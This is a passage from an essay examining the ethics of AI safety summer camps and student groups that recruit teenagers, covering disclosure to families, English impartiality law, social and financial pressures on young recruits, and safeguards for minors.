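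Tillson accepts the test mainly for what he calls momentous propositions, those that people could suffer badly for getting wrong. He imagines that only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A smoker with lung cancer asks why nobody told him, and his doctor answers, "you never asked". The doctor has failed the patient, because people who know something momentous have a duty to volunteer it. For less certain matters, Tillson recommends teaching students to be as confident as the evidence justifies (*On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, 2023).

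Three claims that often go together at a camp come out very differently under these tests.

The claim that "AI could cause catastrophe" can be taught as true at a camp if "could" means only that it is possible. The claim is also very important, especially for students who may go on to build AI. But "could" can suggest anything from a remote chance to a likely outcome, and the probability is an open question. An instructor who shows that catastrophe is possible and then talks as if it were likely has left out most of the argument. Students should hear why informed people give such different estimates, including why some think the danger is small.

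**"This is the most important problem."** To accept this, a student has to compare AI with problems such as poverty and pandemics. The comparison depends on how likely each harm is and how much extra work would reduce it, and on how much weight to give people who don't yet exist, a moral question on which reasonable people disagree. Instructors should therefore teach the claim as open, though they needn't hide their own opinions. Tillson distinguishes between sharing a view and teaching it as the right one, and thinks "I believe" puts less pressure on students than a flat assertion. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith recommend what they call soft-directive teaching, in which the teacher defends a position but invites students to say why it might be wrong. Tillson accepts some of this but worries about sustained advocacy. A researcher who explains over dinner why she chose AI safety is sharing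 a view, but a camp where every speaker gives the same answer for ten days is teaching that view as the right one.

**"You should work on it"** doesn't follow from the first two claims, even if they are true, because it depends on the student. Suppose an average year of work on AI safety does three times as much good as an average year of medical research. A student who would be an average safety researcher but five times as productive as the average medical researcher would do more good in medicine, by five units to three. The student may also have a sick parent to support, or hate programming. Neither the student nor the instructor can know most of this when the student is 16. Staff can describe the work and help students think about whether it would suit them, but they don't know enough to tell a student what to do.

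### What the defenders can say

Defenders of the camps can point out that others already steer these students. Parents and schools push them towards famous universities, and employers offer high salaries. Some of SPARC's sponsors are trading firms. Feinberg thought that, ideally, a neutral state would expose children to "the largest and most random possible assortment of influences", as Millum quotes him. A camp about neglected problems adds to that assortment. This is a good argument for running the camp, but it doesn't excuse hiding the camp's aims, since students already know that Harvard wants applicants and trading firms want employees.

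A second defence is that saying nothing is also a choice. If the staff believe AI could kill or disempower everyone, it would be strange for them to spend ten days teaching future computer scientists and never mention it. Tillson's example of the doctor supports only telling students about the danger, since a doctor who must warn patients about smoking has no duty to recruit them as cancer researchers.

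Older teenagers can also reason about these questions, often better than the adults around them. Even Matthew Clayton, who has one of the strictest views of what parents may teach, would let them pass on a broad view of the good life once a child can understand such views or consent to one, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most 16-year-olds meet that standard. But students who are good at mathematics aren't necessarily good at noticing social pressure. Students mature enough to consider the end of civilisation can also be told who is paying for the camp and why.

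The last defence is that attendance is voluntary and free. On the first point, Ranalli cites Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, who reply that people sometimes choose to enter places where others indoctrinate them. Someone who agrees to attend a camp on reasoning hasn't thereby agreed to a recruitment drive. On the second point, the reader who criticised ESPR at first objected that parents were paying for something they hadn't asked for, and withdrew the objection on learning that the camp was free. But when a camp is free to families, a donor is paying for it, and a family can't judge the offer without knowing what that donor hopes to get.

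### Religious camps, the army and climate strikes

Residential AI safety programs resemble religious camps most closely in method. Both bring young people to live with friendly, committed adults who may hope to change the direction of their lives. But evidence can count for or against many claims about AI. A student could find five years later that some of the instructors' forecasts had failed, while claims about the afterlife are harder to check.

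The religious holidays were more open than ESPR, though. The organisation behind them had "Scripture" in its name, so parents could guess what their children would hear, while ESPR's name refers only to rationality. But the reader had felt uneasy even about the holidays, which suggests that an honest name doesn't settle every question about how staff should treat the children.

Military recruiters ask for far more than any camp does. A recruit signs a binding contract and may have to kill or die, while an ESPR student can go home and never think about AI again. But people know that an army recruiter is there to recruit them, not to teach them general reasoning. A United Nations protocol on children and armed conflict also lets states accept volunteers under 18 only if the decision is genuinely voluntary, the parents give informed consent and the recruit is fully informed about the duties.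 Asking for less doesn't justify a lower standard of honesty at the camps, because they would give up so little by being honest.

Climate activism is the most helpful comparison because it involves a similar chain of claims. A teacher can say that human activity is warming the planet, since scientists have established it. Whether climate change matters more than anything else is a moral and practical judgement, and whether a pupil should miss school on Friday to protest is a personal and political decision. A teacher who goes straight from the first claim to the third is no longer teaching science. An AI safety instructor has even more reason to be careful, because forecasts of what AI will do rest on much less evidence than forecasts of warming.

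### What families should know before they apply

The funder described the camps differently from how the camps described themselves to families. In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote openly about its hopes for SPARC and noted that some of the instructors it admired had a "strong interest in effective altruism". SPARC's current front page for families doesn't mention AI. The two texts date from different years, so they don't prove that SPARC misled anyone in 2016. But the staff must have known about the funder's hopes, because they reviewed the grant page before Open Philanthropy published it.

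The mismatch at Atlas is clearer. Its organisers told applicants that the programme wasn't designed to change their career plans, although Open Philanthropy had funded it for its effect on careers. The Atlas staff may have meant what they said, since their plan could differ from the funder's hope, but a parent would surely have wanted to know about both.

Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing its reasons, but few parents would think to search a foundation's grants database. Camps should tell applicants directly, before they apply, because a student who has already won a place and told their friends will find it much harder to turn down. Parents of applicants under 18 should get the same information. A notice of this kind would take less than a minute to read:

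> Our main donor hopes that some students will later work on making AI safe, and several of our instructors do this work. About five of our 30 classes cover AI, and you can skip any of them. After the camp we will invite you to join an alumni group. We will be just as pleased if you decide that something else matters more.

The staff should include the last sentence only if it is true. They can check by asking themselves whether they would report a thoughtful student who chose medicine as a success in their next grant application or leave that student out.

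If such a notice would put applicants off, that is the best reason to include it, because the information matters to their decisions. Leaf is open about wanting teenagers to do good, yet it has had far more applicants than places, and many of its students are new to these ideas. This suggests that the reader who criticised ESPR was wrong to predict that a camp openly meant to make people more altruistic would attract few people, all of them already altruists.

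A notice would answer the charge of false pretences. It wouldn't stop an instructor from showing disapproval whenever a student prefers another cause, so the camp would still need speakers who disagree with one another and staff who are willing to lose an argument.

### What the law requires

In England, sections 406 and 407 of the Education Act 1996 govern how state-maintained schools handle politics. Section 406 requires local authorities, governing bodies and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in the teaching of any subject, as well as partisan political activities by pupils under 12. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come up at school or in extracurricular activities that the school provides or organises. Separate regulations place similar duties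 on private schools and on academies, which are state-funded but independent of local authorities.

A court considered these sections in 2007, after the government sent Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* to secondary schools. Stewart Dimmock, a school governor, argued that showing it would break the law. The judge found that the film was broadly accurate about the science but promoted a political view and contained nine errors, or departures from mainstream science. Schools could still show it if teachers had guidance that pointed these out, because showing pupils a partisan film isn't the same as promoting its message.

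The government's 2022 guidance on political impartiality makes a similar distinction. Teachers don't have to balance the established facts of climate change with misinformation, but they should treat competing climate policies even-handedly. By analogy, a lesson on how an AI system might deceive its developers would probably not be political, while one on whether governments should halt AI development clearly would be.

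These sections probably do not bind a private summer camp, because they place duties on schools and the authorities responsible for them. In English law, an independent school is broadly one that gives full-time education to at least five pupils of compulsory school age. A ten-day holiday course does not meet that definition, and a 16-year-old at a July camp is over compulsory school age. PAIR, which takes place in Britain, therefore probably falls outside these rules, and SPARC, in California, certainly does. Other laws, such as those on child protection and personal data, can still apply.

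The rules could apply to some of this teaching if a school organised it. A school that invited PAIR's instructors to run an after-school club would have to make sure that pupils heard opposing views on any political issue. A teacher who only passed on a link to the application form would probably not count as organising the teaching.

A camp could still adopt the standard in section 407 voluntarily. This would be less of a burden than it sounds, because the judge in Dimmock's case took "balanced" to mean fair and dispassionate, and didn't require equal time for every view. A class on whether to pause AI development would then present the best arguments on both sides and let students leave undecided.

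## What pressures do young recruits face, and what protects them?

An honest notice can tell a family what a camp is for, but most of the pressure on a recruit comes later, often without anyone breaking a rule. The fullest account from a recruit is by Dave Banerjee, who joined Columbia University's effective altruism group as a first-year student and soon became its president. *University EA groups need fixing* (Banerjee, 2023) describes how he came to put AI safety first within a few months and later decided he had been "duped". He was an undergraduate, so his experience is better evidence about student groups than about camps for 16-year-olds. He also admitted that his tone was more aggressive than he intended.

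### Money and free travel

Three months after Banerjee got involved, organisers flew him to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat that seemed exclusive. A free trip can influence a student even if it has no conditions. It suggests that important people think the student is worth the fare, and the student may feel it would be rude to spend the weekend disagreeing with the hosts.

Pay creates a different pressure because students can come to depend on it. The Washington Post's 2023 article, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, reported that undergraduate leaders could get $14,500 for health insurance on top of their pay. That presumably applied to the few who organised full-time. A student who took a year out on those terms and then changed their mind about AI would have to give up their income and health cover as well as their role.

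Banerjee called his own pay "outrageous" but doubted that it had affected him much. It didn't make him take the job more seriously, and he thought most organisers came from wealthy families anyway. In Open Philanthropy's later surveys, organisers said stipends had increased their hours, which suggests he was wrong about other people. But by his own account, the people he met on the free trip changed his mind before he received a salary.

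The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports many student groups, had already stopped paying its own stipends by default, so organisers had to ask for them. It also held back part of the money until the end of the semester, to check that organisers had done the work. This protected the Centre from organisers who did nothing, but it gave students with doubts a financial reason to stay until then.

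Free travel to conferences became scarcer too. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global 2023 applications are now open* says the events team had previously been able to pay for travel for everyone it accepted, but would now be much more careful about doing so. The team made this change to save money rather than to protect students.

School pupils are now offered much smaller sums than the Atlas Fellowship's scholarships. The listing for Leaf's online course *Dilemmas and dangers in AI* mentions grants of up to £1,000, which students must apply for or earn, to do their own projects with a mentor. A grant of that size is probably too small to keep anyone in a field they no longer believe in.

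### Wanting to agree with people you admire

At the retreat, Banerjee felt lost. People kept mentioning ideas he had never heard of, and he nodded. He knew a few conversations shouldn't change his views much, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home believing it. Afterwards, people in the movement approved when he said so. When he later had doubts, they expected him to explain them, though nobody had asked for his reasons when he agreed.

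Banerjee thinks retreats weaken people's judgement. Disagreeing with the organisers in an unfamiliar place takes courage, so people keep quiet. They also have no time to read the counterarguments, so they have to trust the people around them. By the time they get home and can check what they heard, they are already confident in it and need strong evidence to change their minds.

Bayes' theorem, which ESPR teaches on its example day, shows why agreement among many people can mislead. Suppose a student thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and that an informed person is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. The student then meets ten people who all endorse it.

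| How the ten came to agree | What the student should now believe |
|---|---|
| Each studied the question independently | More than 99% likely |
| All ten took the view from the same essay | 18% likely |
| The organisers invited only people who agreed | Still 10% likely |

The student can't easily tell these cases apart over dinner. Banerjee's retreat was for people who ran longtermist groups, so it was probably closer to the last case than to the first.

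Organisers can create this kind of agreement without meaning to. In the last week of an introductory course, Banerjee asked five participants what they thought the most pressing problem was. Two said global health, two said AI safety and one said climate change. He urged the two who chose AI safety, neither of whom had any background in AI, to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses. He didn't follow up with the other three. A newcomer who met those two at the next stage might reasonably have thought that everyone who finished the course considered AI safety the most pressing problem.

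One person who replied to Banerjee thought groups do this partly because it is much easier to report how many new AI safety researchers they have produced than how many members have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. This person was very worried about AI and had felt social pressure to hold particular views, including high estimates of the risk.

Another commenter had worked with CFAR, a rationality organisation whose workshops deliberately used an intense atmosphere to make people more open to new ways of thinking. The commenter considered this inherently risky, but said the staff used it only to teach methods of thinking and never discussed how to apply them to AI safety. That defence doesn't fully apply to SPARC and ESPR, which CFAR once sponsored, because they have a similar live-in format and teach some AI safety.

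Banerjee's essay also contains evidence that retreats are less powerful than he feared. He ran one for newcomers from four universities. The atmosphere was good, but he didn't persuade any of them to take effective altruism seriously. He suspected that he was overestimating how much organisers influence people, because those who stay tend to have already held similar views. His own conversion lasted only several months, until he reread some criticism of the movement.

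The leader of the Centre for Effective Altruism's university groups team replied to Banerjee in a personal capacity. The leader accepted that retreats could go well or badly, but disagreed that they work mainly by getting people to stop using their judgement. The leader thought retreats give students time to consider large questions and meet people who have acted on the answers, though students should also have another community to go back to. The team tests prospective organisers with counterarguments, and most often turns groups down because the organisers agree with ideas they don't understand.

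The test is sensible, but it was already in use when Banerjee wrote and hadn't prevented what he described. The Centre has also had few people to check on what groups do. When its mentoring scheme for new groups was just starting, the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff covered roughly 100 groups.

Funders and critics also disagree about what makes a good recruit. Bergal and Zabel put open-mindedness first, but they also listed "taking ideas seriously", which means being ready to act on a surprising conclusion, as a desirable quality in an organiser. Banerjee thinks newcomers do this before they can tell a good argument from a bad one. They can both be right if organisers have had a few years to learn to judge arguments and first-year students haven't.

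### Friends who share the belief

In the interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the researcher Shazeda Ahmed recalls meeting people in effective altruism clothing who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. Friendship can evidently keep people around after they have begun to doubt the ideas. But these people told an outsider about their doubts, so the pressure on them can't have been overwhelming.

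Banerjee thought it a bad sign if people feared losing a friend once they no longer appeared to be having an impact. His own friendships seem to have survived, since he planned to keep spending time with the other organisers after he left.

Shared housing can make a group harder to leave, because a student who falls out with the other members may also have to find somewhere else to live. Some camp alumni have had chances to live together, in ESPR's London residency and in the Silicon Valley house that SPARC alumni led. Nothing suggests that anyone there felt trapped, but a 17-year-old away from home for the first time has less money and experience to fall back on than an adult.

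Wise, Sasi and Messinger wrote *Our boring advice for teens* (2022) after one of them had a call with a young person and noticed how many other young people were in the effective altruism movement. The advice covers living away from home and balancing personal and professional relationships, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our writing & resources*. A community organiser in Germany, commenting on *Pitfalls to consider when community building with young people*, said that any programme for school pupils should repeatedly encourage them to explore other ideas and keep friends with no connection to effective altruism. This encouragement is easy to give, and students who followed it would have other friends and interests to turn to if they changed their minds.

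### Reading, forecasts and prizes from the same people

Outside critics worry more about where recruits get their information than about any one retreat. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines the community's online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, and argues that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student can get a reading list, a forecast, a career plan and prize money from people who already know one another and start from similar assumptions.

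Their paper opens with an imagined undergraduate who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses a career in AI risk and takes a job building language models. The student notices only then how much one community has shaped these decisions and is shaping other people's views of AI. Nobody in the story lies or threatens anyone, so it is a useful example of pressure that child protection rules wouldn't cover. But because the story is invented, it isn't evidence of how many real students follow this path, or how many of them regret it.

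Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped create a first-year class on preventing human extinction, made a related criticism in the Washington Post. He said the forums worked like peer review in that writers revised their posts in response to comments, but no experts checked the work. He called the result "a kind of alternate universe" that leaves out academics. Edwards and a colleague had themselves received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy to start a research initiative on existential risk.

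Edwards's experience also suggests that recruiters aren't the only cause of students' interest. He began developing the class in 2018 and soon noticed that some students cared more about AI destroying humanity than about surveillance, misinformation or autonomous weapons. Open Philanthropy's fellowship for student organisers didn't start until 2022.

Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI work, told the Post that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and others argued that the AI safety movement drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms deciding who gets a mortgage. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, replied that those harms also deserved a strong response and had the same root cause, AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. He said the foundation had focused on the larger risks because others thought them too speculative.

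Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue that published Ahmed's paper, told Hendrix that the money creates a "funnel" drawing scientists and policy people into one ideology, and asked how many other views could have been heard instead. Ahmed added that some professors had taken grants from FTX's Future Fund, sometimes to get out of teaching for a term, without looking into the ideas behind the money. If professors don't look into those ideas, a teenager with a free place at a camp is even less likely to do so.

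The critics' evidence shows only that agreement within a close community with its own funders and forums is weaker support for its views than it seems, and that students need to hear from people outside it. The community could still be right about AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* acknowledges that researchers avoided some of academia's problems by working apart from it, but suggests they may also have lost some of its strengths. Universities have begun to reduce this separation. By 2023, Stanford was planning a regular computer science class on alignment, taught by a postdoctoral fellow instead of by students.

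The person who described social pressure in reply to Banerjee proposed separating AI safety from effective altruism. Another reader feared that this would leave each side with fewer people to disagree with. Since Kairos took over the AI safety student groups, they have largely separated from the effective altruism ones, so they are now less likely to include someone who would rather work on malaria.

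### Fear for the future

Banerjee mockingly summarises the introductory course as one where the world might end in the fourth week and AI kills everyone in the sixth. Stanford's organiser used the prospect of extinction in his first email to students. Members of these groups also compare their "P(doom)", a personal estimate of how likely AI is to end in disaster. The pressure described to Banerjee suggests that a high number might make someone seem serious. If so, students can frighten one another more than the evidence justifies.

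Short timelines are especially hard on the youngest recruits. An instructor who expects AI to overtake human researchers within a few years may also believe that a 16-year-old won't finish training in time to help. A student who hears both claims has good reason to be afraid and is told they can do little to help.

In a 2025 post on the Centre's list of resources, three Centre staff members concluded that the evidence "lightly points toward" effective altruism being good or neutral for most people's wellbeing. This is somewhat reassuring about the movement as a whole, but it could be true even if a minority suffered badly. Teenagers at an AI camp may also react differently from adults who chose to stay in the movement.

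Young people can be distressed by a global threat without going to a camp about it, as climate change shows. Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries and found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change. More than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. A camp is responsible for any worry it adds to what students bring with them, but it might also reduce their worry by introducing them to others who share it.

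A camp could measure its effect on students' anxiety by giving them the same short questionnaire before they arrive, on the last day and three months later. Giving it to applicants who narrowly missed a place as well would show whether the news had made everyone more anxious. Staff would also need to decide beforehand what to do about a worrying answer.

### Specialising early or leaving university

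One argument for reaching people young is that they have free time. *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020) argued that they can use it to explore ideas, especially between school and university, but conceded that getting involved too early "might be bad for people". A student who commits to one field at 16 loses some of that exploration.

The camps also make unusual choices seem more normal. Chen said SPARC had made him readier to take paths such as a gap year or his own decision to train for the IMO instead of attending high school. That can be valuable for a student with a clear plan. In AI safety, though, a student who expects the decisive years to come soon may see little point in finishing a degree. Kairos's estimate that the most promising 30% of its participants begin useful work within five to nine months could encourage the other 70% to leave school too early.

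Experienced members can add to this pressure with well-meant encouragement. Banerjee thinks that when a newcomer says they care about AI safety, people get excited and suggest courses and internships, but rarely ask why. He would like them to ask, even though some students might then decide against AI safety.

Some organisers are thinking about giving students more encouragement. In a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone who runs online programmes wrote that the post's success stories had made personal encouragement seem more important. But the same kind of encouragement may have persuaded other students, whose stories the post didn't tell, to give up a good degree for work that didn't suit them.

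A student who wants to try full-time research can do it over a summer, or on a leave of absence with a guaranteed place to return to. A funder could require one of these for anyone who hasn't finished a degree. The student would lose little if the work went well, and could go back much more easily if it didn't.

### Adults who may later hire them

AI safety is a small field, so an instructor who is friendly to a 17-year-old at a summer programme may review their job application five years later. The instructor may also know the people who run the next programme and the foundation that funds it. These connections can help the student, but they also make it harder to refuse a favour, argue in class or report bad behaviour.

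University groups have a similar problem, though the people involved are nearly the same age. Bergal and Zabel noted that student organisers handle "tricky interpersonal issues" without a full-time manager of their own. The first person to hear an 18-year-old's complaint may therefore be a 20-year-old who is friends with the person it is about.

Mixing ages at a camp makes this harder. In *What should all camps for HSers have all in one place*, a checklist for high school camps, Messinger (2022) recommends narrowing the age range, especially in Britain. In a mixed group, some students can legally drink and others can't, older students may resent the rules, and romances are more likely to involve an age gap. If a camp has good reason to mix ages, she advises telling the older students in advance that the same rules apply to them.

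ESPR has narrowed its age range slightly. ESPR's *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo* invited applicants aged 16 to 20, and the camp now accepts those aged 16 to 19. But PAIR, which takes place in England, admits students up to 21. FABRIC says its venue has around 20 bedrooms. With about 30 students and a dozen staff, most people would have to share, so the camp needs a clear rule about who shares with whom.

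### The safeguards that exist

The Centre for Effective Altruism has done the most to give these programmes common guidance. In 2021 it asked anyone planning a programme for high school students to register with its community health team. It warned that working with minors brings extra risks, but thought it "not normally worth significantly changing, delaying, or scaling down projects" because of them. That is reasonable for homesickness, which no camp can prevent entirely, but it would be a bad rule for a camp that had no insurance or hadn't checked its staff.

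Messinger's checklist, which came a year later, is firmer. Messinger puts legal and safety matters first, calls them "absolutely crucial", and tells camps to prepare for accidents, allergic reactions, panic attacks, bullying and students who want to go home early. The checklist also has a heading for clarity of purpose and transparency, so at least one person advising the camps saw openness as part of looking after students.

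The Centre has since become stricter about its own activities, as the table shows.

| Programme | Ages | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global conferences | 18 and over | Once admitted minors with a chaperone; its insurance no longer allows this |
| Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Virtual Program Application* (online courses) | 18 and over | Minors may not join "at this time" |
| Apart Research | Mainly adults, with some aged 16–17 | Written parental consent, legal checks and insurance |
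| PAIR | 16–21 | Nobody under 16, because of the venue |

Turning minors away protects them from what might happen at a conference, but it doesn't make them less interested. A keen 17-year-old may instead go to a specialist camp or an event meant for adults that lets in a few younger people.

Apart Research, which runs AI safety fellowships and short research events called sprints, has a policy on minors. The September 2025 version requires written permission from parents, who must first be told how the programme, its mentoring and its supervision work, and when Apart is and isn't responsible for their child. Staff must find out when the law requires them to report suspected harm, and check the employment rules for interns under 18. Apart also requires suitable insurance, including cover for abuse.

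In England, the law adds a check on camp staff. Someone who teaches under-18s unsupervised on four or more days in a 30-day period is generally doing "regulated activity", and an organisation commits an offence if it knowingly lets a person barred from working with children do it. This would usually cover instructors at a ten-day camp. The check can reveal a known danger, but not whether an instructor reacts badly when students disagree.

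Students and parents can also complain to the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose community health team has handled conflicts and unfair treatment. The team says in *Community health* that it has advised programmes for high school students on preventing problems. Its contact form is anonymous by default, and one of the people who answer it has worked on safeguarding for a British school outreach project. The team also keeps a list of people who have caused problems, which it uses to warn organisations that might admit, hire or fund them.

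That list could protect students at several programmes at once, which no single camp can do. But the team belongs to the same movement as many of the people it might have to investigate, and students at an AI safety club with no link to effective altruism may never have heard of the team. So each programme should also give students the name of someone outside the field they can complain to, and tell them how to reach the local child protection authority.

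It isn't clear how many of the camps publish a policy as detailed as Apart's. Parents can ask to see a camp's policy before accepting a place, and ask whether staff may message students privately, travel alone with them or pay them for work. A camp could also promise that no instructor will offer a student a job, a grant or a room until several months after the camp, to give the student time to talk things over at home.
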